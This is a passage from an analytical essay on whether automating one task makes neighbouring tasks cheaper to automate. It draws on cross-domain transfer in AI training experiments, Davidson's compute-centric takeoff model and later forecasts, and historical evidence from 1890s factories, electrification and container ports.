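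Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes which problem-solving strategies a model prefers. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies Qwen used in up to 16 attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The model improves in another subject if a strategy that works in mathematics also works there, but gets worse if that subject needs a strategy that training has suppressed.

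Other work also finds that transfer depends on the pair of subjects. *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a 2026 survey of training environments, reports strong transfer among mathematics, code and science but very little for abstract logic. It also reports that training on harder problems can make a model worse at similar but easier ones. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes experiments that trained a small Qwen model on one subject at a time. Training on other subjects interfered more with mathematics and science than with logic and puzzles.

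These results do not fully fit the economic model. Its weights are never negative, so more data can't make a machine worse at any task, but training a language model on one subject often makes it worse at another. A developer can avoid this harm by keeping separate models or mixing subjects in training, but both cost money. Large AI companies already train on many subjects at once, so the harm may be smaller in practice than in experiments that train small models on one subject.

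Recordings of people at work may not spread automation to other tasks, because they are examples to imitate, and imitation transferred worst in both controlled experiments. A developer would probably get more transfer by turning the recordings into tasks that a model can attempt and a program can check.

### Transfer between office work and software

Mathematics problems are very different from the work in most jobs. Experiments with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, resemble that work more closely.

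*Terminal-Universe* (2026) turned records of AI agents working on software projects into about 10,300 training examples and trained a Qwen model on them. The model's average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 47% to 50%. This is close to the channel in the economic model, since records of machines doing one kind of work improved a machine at another. But the two kinds of work are closely related and the gain is small. The researchers did not test whether command-line records help with software projects.

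*ROSS* (2026), which retrained models on selected parts of their own earlier attempts, also found small gains. Scores for using tools over several turns of conversation rose from 44.1% to 45.6% after further training on mathematics, and from 46.3% to 49.4% after further training on code. The code training lowered the score on one mathematics competition by 1.8 points and raised the scores on two others by 1.6 and 2.7 points.

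In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) found transfer between less similar tasks. They trained a larger Qwen model on 363 simulated office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files, web browsers and command lines. None of the tasks was software engineering. They first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

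| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Varied tasks with software tools (Toolathlon) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| Fixing problems in software projects (SWE-Bench Pro) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The model also tested its code more often, running a formal test in 73.3% of attempts at 731 software tasks, up from 37.5%. Checking one's work is useful in almost any job, so this kind of habit could plausibly carry over between tasks that share no documents or subject matter.

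Mehta and colleagues did only one full training run and could not calculate confidence intervals. The model may have picked up general skills from Kimi K2.6 rather than from the office tasks, and the researchers did not test the two stages of training separately.

None of these experiments measures a spillover in cost. A six-point rise on a software test, for example, doesn't show how much cheaper it has become to automate software work. A more direct experiment would take two copies of a model, one already trained on a related task, and count how many examples each needed to reach the same standard on a new task. If the experienced copy needed 2,000 examples and the other 10,000, the spillover would be the saved cost of collecting and using 8,000 examples, provided the developer would have trained the first skill anyway.

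### Can simulated practice replace workplace records?

AI companies are pursuing both sources of data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia cite a 2026 Reuters report that Meta planned to record its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI. They also describe firms that build virtual offices, with an email inbox, a chat account and a web browser, where an AI system can practise a whole job. Other companies pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to prepare training data. Farboodi, Koh and Xia expect such paid data to matter mainly at the start, until machines can do a task well enough to produce data through ordinary work.

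Mehta and colleagues' results suggest that simulated practice can replace some workplace records, since training on a few hundred invented tasks improved performance well outside the training set. But all the tests were artificial too. The researchers also dropped 27 of their 430 tasks because these relied on outside services that limit how often a program can use them, or did not run the same way each time, and such problems are common in real offices. Repeating the same tasks for a second and third round did not help and eventually made the model worse, so developers may need a steady supply of new tasks, and workplace records are one source.

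Simulation is likely to work best for general skills, such as reconciling two spreadsheets or checking a result before sending it. It can't reveal that a particular supplier always adds a delivery charge unless somebody who knows this includes it. A firm still needs its own records or staff for facts like these, or a system that can ask for them.

If simulation supplies most of the data, automation speeds up but the data spillover shrinks. A developer who can train a matching program in a virtual office doesn't have to wait for real firms to automate invoice entry. The power law would also matter less, because data for the last tasks would depend on how well somebody can simulate them and check the results, rather than on how often people do them.

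## How forecasts of AI training requirements treat the spillover

Many AI forecasts work from training compute and leave out data. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) presented a detailed early example, the Full Takeoff Model. The dates it predicted are now mostly of historical interest, but later forecasts still use its way of linking compute to tasks. The model also relies on an argument about practical barriers to automation that is easy to mistake for an argument about spillovers.

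### How the Full Takeoff Model works

The model covers cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, this includes working out where the leak is and how to move the wrench, but not physically moving it. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020.

The share of tasks that AI can do depends on the effective compute in the largest training run so far:

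Effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10³² operations and training it to do all of them would take 10³⁶. The ratio between the two, 10,000, is the effective FLOP gap. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, the usual unit of computation.) Forecasters normally give the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of which there are four here. The time from 20% to 100%, which Davidson calls takeoff, is roughly the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the speed at which effective compute grows.

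That speed depends partly on AI itself. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three CES production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In each period, the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI's work on those tasks raises output and speeds up research, so the next training run is larger and uses better chips and algorithms. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" and spend much more once AI can do about 6% of tasks.

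With the best-guess settings, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about five if it helps. Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn settings, and the median takeoff was 2.9 years.

A task counts only if AI can "readily" do it. This means the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable, and organisations could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. If AI could match invoices only after an office had spent three years reorganising its records, that task wouldn't count. For AI to readily *automate* a task, there must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

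### A fixed requirement for every task

The model's code works out all the training requirements from two numbers, the requirement for 100% of tasks (*T*) and the gap. It takes the seventh root of the gap, *u*, and divides *T* by a power of *u*. The table shows the results for the best-guess gap and for a gap of two orders of magnitude:

| Share of tasks | Formula | Gap of 4 orders | Gap of 2 orders |
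|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the starting point) | *T*/*u*^10.5 | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10³³ |
| 5% | *T*/*u*^9.5 | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 1.9 × 10³³ |
| 10% | *T*/*u*^8.5 | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 3.7 × 10³³ |
| 20% | *T*/*u*^7 | 1.0 × 10³² | 1.0 × 10³⁴ |
| 50% | *T*/*u*^4 | 5.2 × 10³³ | 7.2 × 10³⁴ |
| 100% | *T* | 1.0 × 10³⁶ | 1.0 × 10³⁶ |

None of these formulas depends on which tasks machines already do, so the model has no automation spillover. In the model, automating invoice matching takes equally capable AI whether an office has already automated invoice entry or still works from paper.

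Tasks do affect one another in other ways. If AI takes over half the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half, and research at least doubles in speed. The compute needed for each remaining task then becomes available sooner, but the amount needed stays the same. Automation can also make it harder to replace people completely. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the longer document behind Davidson's summary, gives the example of people who stop writing emails and spend the time coding instead. Replacing them as coders then takes more copies of AI.

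The definition of "readily" gives a good reason to include a spillover. Suppose AI trained with 10³³ operations could match digital invoices, but digitising them would take an office two years. Matching is not readily automatable there until AI can work from paper invoices, which might take 10³⁴ training operations. In an office that already digitised its invoices to automate invoice entry, 10³³ is enough. The training requirement for the same task differs tenfold depending on what the office has already automated, but the model has to use one figure for both offices.

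### Where the estimate of the gap comes from

Nobody can measure the gap directly. The *Takeoff speeds report* combines eight kinds of indirect evidence and gives each a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Suggested gap in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for all tasks | At most 12 | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | At most about 9 | 3 |
| How long a system must work before its trainers can judge the result | More than 5 | 2 |
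| Differences between subjects | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one subject | About 5 | 3 |
| Brain size across animal species | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Brain size among people | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Practical barriers to partial automation | Smaller than the rest suggests | 4 |

Some of the evidence on differences between subjects comes from language tests. If the trend in early GPT models held, AI would need four to five orders of magnitude more compute to score 90% on the hardest test than on the easiest. Davidson lowers this gap to three orders of magnitude, mainly because training has become more efficient, then adds two because paid work is more varied than the tests.

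A bolder argument extrapolates from human brains. Studies suggest that a brain 10% larger adds about 4.5 IQ points. A brain ten times larger is about 24 such steps away, which would add roughly 110 points, and Davidson thinks that would be enough to go from under 20% of tasks to nearly all of them. An AI model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much training compute, so the gap between those two levels of automation would be two orders of magnitude of compute. However, no human brain is remotely that large, and the argument doesn't account for AI's uneven abilities. Davidson points out that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which somebody with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally.

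Davidson's overall estimate of the gap is four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer argues that this may be too low. The gap spans the easiest to the hardest tasks in the economy, so progress within a single game such as Go is weak evidence of its size. The reviewer also objects to averaging estimates that are lower bounds, since the gap must be at least as large as the highest of them. This criticism seems right, and it leaves the practical barriers as the main reason to expect a small gap.

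### The argument from practical barriers

The argument in the *Takeoff speeds report* has five steps:

1. A high-level task, such as giving a presentation, consists of many smaller tasks, such as finding articles, making a plan, writing the text and checking for errors.
2. Before AI can do everything, most of its economic effect will probably come from doing some of these smaller tasks while people do the rest.
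3. Dividing the work in this way may be difficult. An AI that can write a presentation from a suitably formatted plan is not much use if nobody produces plans in that format.
4. So AI may do little of a high-level task until it can do nearly all of it.
5. High-level tasks require many of the same abilities, so AI may become able to do most of them at about the same time.

If this is right, AI goes from doing very little to doing everything over a narrow range of compute. The one-year limit in the definition of "readily" strengthens the argument because it rules out slow reorganisation. Davidson expects AI to cross even a large gap in less than 20 years, which would give firms less time to rearrange their work than a transition lasting many decades.

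Step 3 is weaker now that a language model can work from a plan in almost any format. Demirer and colleagues found that most runs of AI tasks are only one task long, which counts against step 4 because it shows that people do use AI for isolated pieces of work. But people usually stay involved, and the argument may still hold for automation that needs nobody's attention. Step 5 conflicts with the evidence on differences between subjects, which suggests that some tasks need far more compute than others.

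A spillover would also weaken Davidson's argument at step 3. If an office automates planning, the software will probably produce every plan in the same format, which removes the obstacle to automating the writing. The argument assumes that such obstacles last until AI is nearly able to do the whole job.

### The toy model with 100 tasks

Davidson illustrates the argument with a toy model. It has 100 low-level tasks, and each high-level task needs 90 of them. AI can partially automate a high-level task only once it can do 80 of those 90 low-level tasks. AI becomes able to do the low-level tasks one at a time, in random order.

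To find when partial automation starts, picture the 90 necessary tasks in a row. The ten unnecessary ones can fall into any of 91 places: before the first, between any two, or after the last. On average, 10/91 of a task falls into each, so

Average position of the *k*th necessary task = *k* × (1 + 10/91) = *k* × 101/91

This gives 88.8 for the 80th necessary task and 99.9 for the 90th, so on average, partial automation of a high-level task starts when AI can do about 89 of the 100 low-level tasks and finishes when it can do nearly all of them. Without the barrier, it would start after the first or second low-level task.

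The next table extends the example to an economy with many equally valuable high-level tasks, each of which needs its own random set of 90:

| Low-level tasks AI can do | Work automated without the barrier | Work automated with the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 0% |
| 50 | 50% | 0% |
| 85 | 85% | 1% |
| 87 | 87% | 11% |
| 88 | 88% | 31% |
| 89 | 89% | 63% |
| 90 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

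With the barrier, automation passes 20% at the 88th low-level task instead of the 20th, leaving 12 low-level tasks before full automation instead of 80. If each low-level task required the same percentage increase in compute, a gap of four orders of magnitude would shrink to 0.6 orders of magnitude. The last task still needs as much compute as before.

The jump is so sudden because high-level tasks overlap almost completely. Suppose each needed only 9 of the 100 low-level tasks, and could be partially automated once 8 of those were automated. The average starting point would be 81, close to 89, but the standard deviation would be about 12 low-level tasks instead of 1, so automation would spread much more gradually.

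### Two ways to narrow the gap

Practical barriers narrow the gap by delaying the start of automation, whereas a spillover mainly narrows it by bringing the finish forward. A spillover could also help with some of the easiest tasks, but at that stage few neighbouring tasks are automated. In this illustration, both effects reduce the gap to two orders of magnitude:

| | Compute for 20% of tasks | Compute for 100% of tasks | Gap in orders of magnitude |
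|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 10³² | 10³⁶ | 4 |
| With barriers | 10³⁴ | 10³⁶ | 2 |
| With a spillover | 10³² | 10³⁴ | 2 |

Davidson estimates that human investment alone would close a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute in about eight years, and a gap of two orders of magnitude in two to three years. The smaller gap takes less than half as long because AI companies can quickly gain about one order of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run.

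So takeoff is five or six years shorter in both cases, but only the spillover brings full automation sooner. With the spillover, AI can do 20% of tasks on the same date as before and the rest two to three years after that, so full automation comes five or six years sooner. With the barriers, AI reaches the 20% mark later and full automation comes no sooner. In the Full Takeoff Model, full automation comes later than before, because AI starts helping with research later. A forecaster who used a smaller gap to represent a spillover, and left *T* unchanged, would therefore move the date of full automation in the wrong direction.

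Lowering *T* as well doesn't fully solve the problem. With *T* at 10³⁴ and a gap of two, the code gives the right requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks. But it raises the requirement for the easiest 5% about fivefold, from 3.7 × 10³⁰ to 1.9 × 10³¹, even though help with the hardest tasks shouldn't make the easiest ones harder.

A spillover also depends on what firms have installed. If AI companies trained better systems but no office used them, no office would have digitised any invoices as a result, and the requirement for the hardest tasks would still be 10³⁶. A model with fixed requirements treats this case the same as one in which offices automate every task as soon as they can.

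### Is a delay the same as a smaller gap?

The model leaves out the time organisations take to put AI to use. Davidson partly makes up for this by using a smaller gap, since the definition of "readily" excludes tasks that would take more than a year to reorganise. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* doubts that this works in every case.

Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2038. If firms always take two years to install it, they automate those shares of tasks in 2032 and 2040, so the transition still takes eight years. It gets shorter only if the delay shrinks. If the delay falls from five years at the start to one at the end, the dates are 2035 and 2039, and the transition takes four years.

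The reviewer's example is a runaway improvement in software, in which AI researchers write better AI, which writes better AI still, in ever shorter cycles. This requires the time between making an improvement and using it to approach zero. If every improvement takes at least three months to put into use, the cycles can't become shorter than three months, however small the gap is.

Davidson expects delays to be short where they would matter most to the model. AI research and chip production face fewer regulations than work that involves customers, and better AI may help organisations install it faster. Davidson also lengthened the model's takeoff times by about 30% to allow for delays and other frictions. These replies are reasonable for an AI company automating its own research, but less convincing for an accounts office, which has to deal with auditors, suppliers and old software. The reviewer's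 proposal to model the delay explicitly would suit the accounts office better.

### Are easy tasks tied to hard ones?

Another objection is that the code's formulas can lower the compute estimate for easy tasks when the estimate for the hardest tasks rises. Suppose a forecaster learns that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than expected. *T* is then 10³⁹, seven orders of magnitude above the 10³² that 20% of tasks still need. The code lowers the requirement for the easiest 5% from 3.7 × 10³⁰ to 3.2 × 10²⁹, although the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. With Davidson's other best guesses, AI reaches 6% of tasks about two and a half years sooner, and the surge in investment also comes sooner.

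One way to fix this is to set the requirements for the easiest tasks as fixed fractions of the requirement for 20% automation. New information about the hardest tasks then doesn't change the requirements for the easiest ones.

The objection to the original formulas holds. One of Davidson's reasons for expecting a large gap is that some tasks need training in which a system works for months before anyone can judge the result, and this makes hard tasks harder without making easy ones easier. The objection applies equally to spillovers, which lower the requirements for some tasks and not for others. The original formulas still have the convenience of describing the whole spread in difficulty with one number, and if tasks vary more than expected, the easiest may be easier as well as the hardest harder.

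### Do later models let tasks depend on each other?

Epoch AI's GATE model takes the idea of the gap from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model but replaces the curve with a steady rise. In Davidson's model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds more tasks than the one before, from about 9% of all tasks at the beginning to 22% near the end. So even without a spillover, automation could speed up as it approaches completion, and such a speed-up would not be evidence that a spillover exists.

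GATE ranks tasks in a fixed order of difficulty. The cost of running AI on a task depends on the task's place in that order and on the size of the largest training run. Economic incentives can therefore change when AI takes over a task, but not the order in which it takes over tasks. For example, automating invoice entry could not move matching ahead of another task.

Two features of GATE resemble a spillover. In an optional version, investors are unsure how much compute automation requires and revise their beliefs as tasks are automated. If AI takes over some tasks unexpectedly early, they may invest more, and other tasks follow sooner. But automating one task doesn't change how much compute the others require; investors only learn more about those fixed requirements. GATE also lets people move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, which makes those tasks less of a bottleneck but no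 easier to automate. Epoch AI lists the missing role of data among the model's limitations, and Farboodi, Koh and Xia's model includes it.

Some newer forecasts track AI's ability to complete long tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at almost all cognitive tasks. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models did, largely because it assumes AI will speed up research less before then.

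One of its parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of AI's coding time horizon is than the last. The forecast depends heavily on this parameter. In a forum comment to titotal, a critic of the earlier models, a user reports setting it so that the horizon grows exponentially with training compute, as it arguably has in recent years. With that setting, full automation of coding arrives only in 2042. If the parameter is set so that doublings get easier, one gain in ability makes the next easier to achieve. This is the closest these forecasts come to a spillover, but the gain comes from AI's abilities, so it would be the same for an office that has automated nothing.

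METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the deliberately cautious assumption that the time horizon does not accelerate in this way. In its model, AI's share of AI research rises as systems become more capable, approaching 100% without ever reaching it. Like the AI Futures Model, it leaves out the effects of the wider economy on AI progress, so it does not account for changes in how ordinary offices organise their work.

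### Which estimates events have overtaken

Davidson assumed that the efficiency of AI training software would double every 2.5 years, a cautious figure even in 2023. Epoch AI cites an estimated doubling time of about eight months for language models. Davidson estimated that investment in AI software and hardware was in the tens of billions of dollars and expected it to surge once AI could do about 6% of tasks. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI computing was $200 billion in 2024.

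If software efficiency doubles every eight months, it grows nearly threefold a year. If the physical compute in leading models also grows four- to fivefold a year, as the estimate cited by Farboodi, Koh and Xia suggests, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. At that rate, AI companies would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in under four years, instead of Davidson's eight, even if AI did none of the research.

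The largest training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Twelvefold growth each year since then would give roughly 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2026. This rough extrapolation is below the 10³⁰ at which the best-guess curve starts, so on that curve AI should not have taken over any new tasks yet. But Claude alone already covered a third of computer and mathematical work by Anthropic's measure, so the 2023 best guess of the training needed for the easiest tasks was evidently too high.

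The median date of 2043 for full automation of cognitive tasks also looks late now. Even if the last task does need 10³⁶ operations, effective compute would reach that level around 2033 if it kept growing at this rate. Sustaining that growth would take enormous further investment, but AI's own contribution to research makes it easier to sustain.

AI can do the easiest tasks with less compute than Davidson expected. This could mean that tasks of every difficulty need less compute than he expected, or that the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks is wider. To tell which, we would need to know how much compute the hardest tasks require.

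### What a spillover term could look like

A compute-based forecast could include the spillover by letting each task's requirement fall as firms automate the tasks around it. As an illustration:

*R*ⱼ(A) = *R*ⱼ(∅) × 10^(−*s* × *a*ⱼ)

*R*ⱼ(∅) is the training requirement for task *j* when machines do none of the other tasks. *a*ⱼ is the share of tasks adjacent to *j* that machines already do, and *s* is the number of orders of magnitude by which the training requirement falls when machines do all of those adjacent tasks. With *s* = 0, the formula gives the fixed requirements of the existing models.

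Suppose a workflow has five tasks in a row, which need 10³², 10³³, 10³⁴, 10³⁵ and 10³⁶ operations on their own, and *s* is 1. Each middle task has two neighbours, so automating the one before it saves half an order of magnitude. The last task has only one neighbour and saves a whole order. Effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, close to Davidson's average for human investment alone, and reaches 10³² in year 0. The table shows when AI could do each task, depending on how long firms take to install it:

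| Task | No spillover | Spillover, firms take one year | Spillover, firms take two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 0 | Year 0 | Year 0 |
| 2 | Year 2 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| 3 | Year 4 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| 4 | Year 6 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| 5 | Year 8 | Year 6 | Year 8 |

If firms take a year to install AI for each task, the spillover brings the last task forward by two years. It has no effect if they take two years, because by the time a firm has automated one task, AI can do the next without the spillover. At the recent pace of AI progress, about one order of magnitude a year, even a one-year delay would cancel the effect in this example. Spillovers between tasks may therefore matter little when AI improves rapidly, unless organisations also become much faster at using it. A spillover could still save firms money on installation, but it would not determine when the last task could be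 automated.

To estimate *s*, researchers could test a series of AI models, trained with increasing amounts of effective compute, on the same task twice, once with inputs as people normally leave them and once with inputs from an automated neighbouring task. If a model trained with 10²⁷ operations did as well on the automated inputs as one trained with 10²⁸ did on the human ones, automating the neighbouring task would lower the training requirement by one order of magnitude. The result would probably vary a lot between pairs of tasks, so the researchers would need many pairs and a record of which tasks supply inputs to which others.

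This test would miss the savings from chaining, where one check covers several tasks but the inputs stay the same. To measure those savings, researchers would need to compare how reliable AI has to be before firms stop checking a task separately. They would also need to know how long firms take to start relying on AI once it can do a task, since one extra year wipes out the whole gain in the five-task workflow.

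## Evidence from farms, factories and ports

Older technologies offer some evidence of how large spillovers are and how quickly firms respond to them. But firms rarely recorded the costs needed to measure a spillover, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Some of the best-known examples show something other than spillovers.

### A task-by-task record from the 1890s

The most detailed record is the Hand and Machine Labor study, which the US Department of Labor published in 1899. Government agents chose 672 narrowly defined products, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade lace shoes. Of these, 626 were manufactured goods. For each product, the agents described one workshop that used old hand methods and one factory that used the most modern ones. They listed every task in order, with its workers, tools and power source, and the time it took.

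The agents then matched the two lists by numbering the factory's tasks and marking each hand task with the number of the factory task that did the equivalent work. For example, a workshop sanded and set up the body of a sleigh as one task, while a factory split the same work into tasks 2 and 3, so the agents marked the hand task with both numbers.

The results were too complicated for statisticians of the time to summarise. More than a century later, three economic historians digitised them. The table uses figures from Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, which covers about 12,500 factory tasks:

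| Origin of the factory task | Share of factory tasks | Share using steam or water power |
|---|---|---|
| One hand task, kept whole | 46% | 47% |
| Part of a hand task that the factory split | 15% | 62% |
| Several hand tasks merged into one | 4% | 81% |
| Several hand tasks rearranged into several others | 2% | 66% |
| New task | 33% | 37% |
| All | 100% | 48% |

A powered machine could still need a worker. To trim a shoe, for instance, a man held it upside down against a fast-moving blade, and a small slip could ruin the upper.

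A steam engine is the kind of shared equipment that Marx described. All the factories in the study used steam or water power for something, and the agents had looked for the most advanced factories they could find. Yet slightly more than half of the tasks used no power. An engine may well have made many tasks cheaper to mechanise, but for the unpowered ones the saving was too small or no suitable machine existed. One reason, according to the essay *More Machinery, Less Labor?*, is that hides and timber vary from piece to piece, so tanners and woodworkers relied on skilled hands long after machines arrived.

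Factories also created new tasks as they mechanised, and a third of their tasks had no counterpart in workshops. Engineers and firemen, who ran the steam engines, did about 15% of these new tasks, and another 20% or so were supervision, inspection and similar work. New tasks took 16% of the labour time in factories, whereas the hand tasks that factories dropped had taken only 3% of the time in workshops. So even a factory that had mechanised every workshop task would have been some way from full automation.

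### Did dividing the work make it cheaper to mechanise?

Factories used power for 62% of the pieces of split tasks, but for only 47% of the tasks they kept whole. This fits Babbage's view that simple, repeated operations suit machines. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) reports a much wider gap, about 80% to 48%, but it counts a split task as mechanised if any piece used power. That rule alone could produce the gap. If each piece independently had a 48% chance of using power, at least one piece would use it in 73% of tasks split in two and 86% of tasks split in three.

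The smaller gap is harder to dismiss, but machines may have caused the division of labor rather than the reverse. A machine that does only part of a task leaves the rest as a separate task. *The Division of Labor and Economies of Scale in Late Nineteenth Century American Manufacturing* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2014), an earlier draft, argues that the design of machines forced factories to break work down this way. In one of its examples, two men made a plough by hand in 11 tasks, while a factory used 52 workers and 97 tasks, 72 of them with steam power.

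Some of the division and standardisation of work clearly came before the machines, as it did with de Prony's sums. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, note that American manufacturers were dividing work more finely well before steam power spread in the decades after the Civil War, partly because better transport had opened larger markets. Early car production followed the same order. According to figures that Combemale, Ales and colleagues (2021) cite in *How It's Made*, a Ford assembly worker once spent 514 minutes on a round of work before repeating it. Finer division of tasks cut this to 2.3 minutes, and the moving assembly line then cut it to 1.2.

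Growing sales could also explain both the division and the mechanisation. A machine that costs $1,000 a year and saves 5 cents an item pays for itself only if the factory makes more than 20,000 items a year. If output grows from 15,000 to 25,000, the factory may buy such machines for several neighbouring tasks at once, even if no machine makes the others cheaper.

Combemale and colleagues used data from 1899 to estimate how much of a worker's time each task filled, by comparing how long it took with the time for the factory's slowest task. They found that factories mechanised most often where a task kept workers busy and paid middling wages. In their model, a machine for a very short task stands idle for most of the day unless output is high, so dividing work too finely can make it less worthwhile to mechanise.

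Relative to the time each task took by hand, factories needed on average about 40% less time for tasks they had reorganised than for tasks they had kept whole. When Atack and colleagues compared tasks within the same product, the difference shrank to about 6%, which they could not distinguish from zero. Factories seem to have reorganised work most for products that suited factory production anyway.

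The merged tasks are better evidence of a spillover. A shoemaker used one awl to lock the shank of a shoe in place and another to attach the outsole. A heavy-duty sewing machine did both in one operation, so a factory that bought it for the outsole could mechanise the other task at almost no extra cost. But only about 11% of hand tasks were merged like this, and some of the merged tasks used no power.

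### How much of the gain came from machines

In about 4,400 matches between hand and factory work, the factory needed only 17% of the labour time on average. Atack and colleagues estimated how much of this gain came from power by comparing tasks within the same product. Power cut the time by a further 65%, which is a large effect, but it explains only about a third of the overall gain. The calculation uses logarithms, because the effects multiply:

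Share explained = (share of tasks using power × effect of power) / total gain = (0.552 × 1.037) / 1.761 = 32.5%

These estimates imply that factories cut the time for a typical task to about 11% of the hand time when the task used power, and to 30% when it didn't. So even unpowered tasks were more than three times as fast in factories as by hand.

Even a third may be too high, because owners probably mechanised the tasks where they expected to save the most time. To correct for this, the researchers asked a colleague who knew the history of technology to sort the verbs in the task descriptions by how well machines of the period could do them. Machines could do some "cutting" and "sewing", but little "overseeing" or "finishing". When the researchers used only the differences in power use that this sorting predicts, mechanisation explained about a quarter of the gain, although the margin of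 error includes the original estimate.

A finer division of labour accounts for roughly another 16% of the gain. This figure is only an association, though it is adjusted for the hand records being 27 years older on average than the factory records.

The faster hand work made the next machine harder to justify. If reorganising a factory cuts the time a worker needs for a task from ten minutes to three, a new machine saves only three minutes of wages instead of ten. Reorganising a factory around its first machines could therefore delay the mechanisation of other tasks, even if it made those tasks cheaper to mechanise. Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model predicts a similar delay, but because human work gets better rather than faster.

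### Electric motors and old factory buildings

Electrification is the standard example of a technology that brought benefits only after firms had reorganised around it. Steam engines already drove most factory machinery, so electric motors mostly replaced other machines rather than human labour. Electrification is therefore better evidence of delayed benefits than of spillovers from automating one task to automating others.

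*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the older system of factory power. A steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

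Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. By 1889 their capacity had passed 15,000 horsepower, about 0.25% of the factory total. Steam still supplied around 80% at the turn of the century, but motors had overtaken it by 1920 and reached about 78% in 1929.

At first, owners used motors to turn the old shafts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver but kept its belts, friction losses and rows of machines. Other factories later gave each group of machines a motor and a short shaft, and eventually many gave every machine its own motor.

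The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous by comparing it with the slow payoff from computers, for example in *Computer and Dynamo*. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation, which is that owners had no reason to replace factories that still worked. The large gains came only in the 1920s, when separate motors for each machine became common. Devine gives these figures for US manufacturing, with 1879 set to 100:

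| Year | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the decade before 1919 and by 72% in the decade after. The power capacity of factories also began to grow faster than their capital. Separate motors would produce this pattern, because each needs enough power for its own heaviest load, while a shared engine only has to cover the combined load at any one moment.

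The timing fits David's account, but assembly lines spread in the same years, and national totals can't distinguish their effects. Comparing old factories with new ones would be more convincing. An owner who built a factory in 1910 had no shafts to scrap, so if old buildings caused the delay, new factories should have adopted separate motors first and gained from them sooner.

Wiring a factory probably did make other tasks cheaper to automate, because the owner could then install a new machine for any task almost anywhere without extending a shaft. Devine's totals don't include the cost of adding a machine, so they can't show how large this effect was. Owners who already had shafts gained less from wiring than those starting from scratch, which discouraged further change.

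### The shipping container

Container shipping fits the definition of a spillover much better. Until the 1950s, dockworkers loaded most general cargo piece by piece, as sacks, barrels and crates of every shape. In 1956 the American ship *Ideal X* carried 58 containers from Newark to Houston, and over the next decade or so the industry agreed on standard sizes and corner fittings. A crane could then grip a box of shoes the same way as a box of machine parts. Nobody would have packed cargo in boxes too heavy to lift by hand if there had been no cranes, so mechanised loading was both a cause and a result of the standardisation.

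Decades later, the same fittings made it easier to automate the next tasks, carrying the boxes across the yard and stacking them. A terminal in Rotterdam began doing this with driverless vehicles and automatic cranes in 1993. If ships had still arrived full of loose sacks and barrels, those machines would have been far harder to build. But they also needed computers and sensors that did not exist in 1956, so the boxes account for only part of the fall in cost.

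Automation has spread unevenly across ports, even though they handle standardized containers. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, found that all ten of the largest US container ports used some automation, such as automated gates, but only four used automated equipment to load, unload or move containers. CBS News lists three US terminals as fully automated, one in Long Beach and two in Los Angeles. Machines carry and stack the containers at these terminals. At semi-automated terminals, machines stack the containers, but people drive the vehicles that bring them from the ship.

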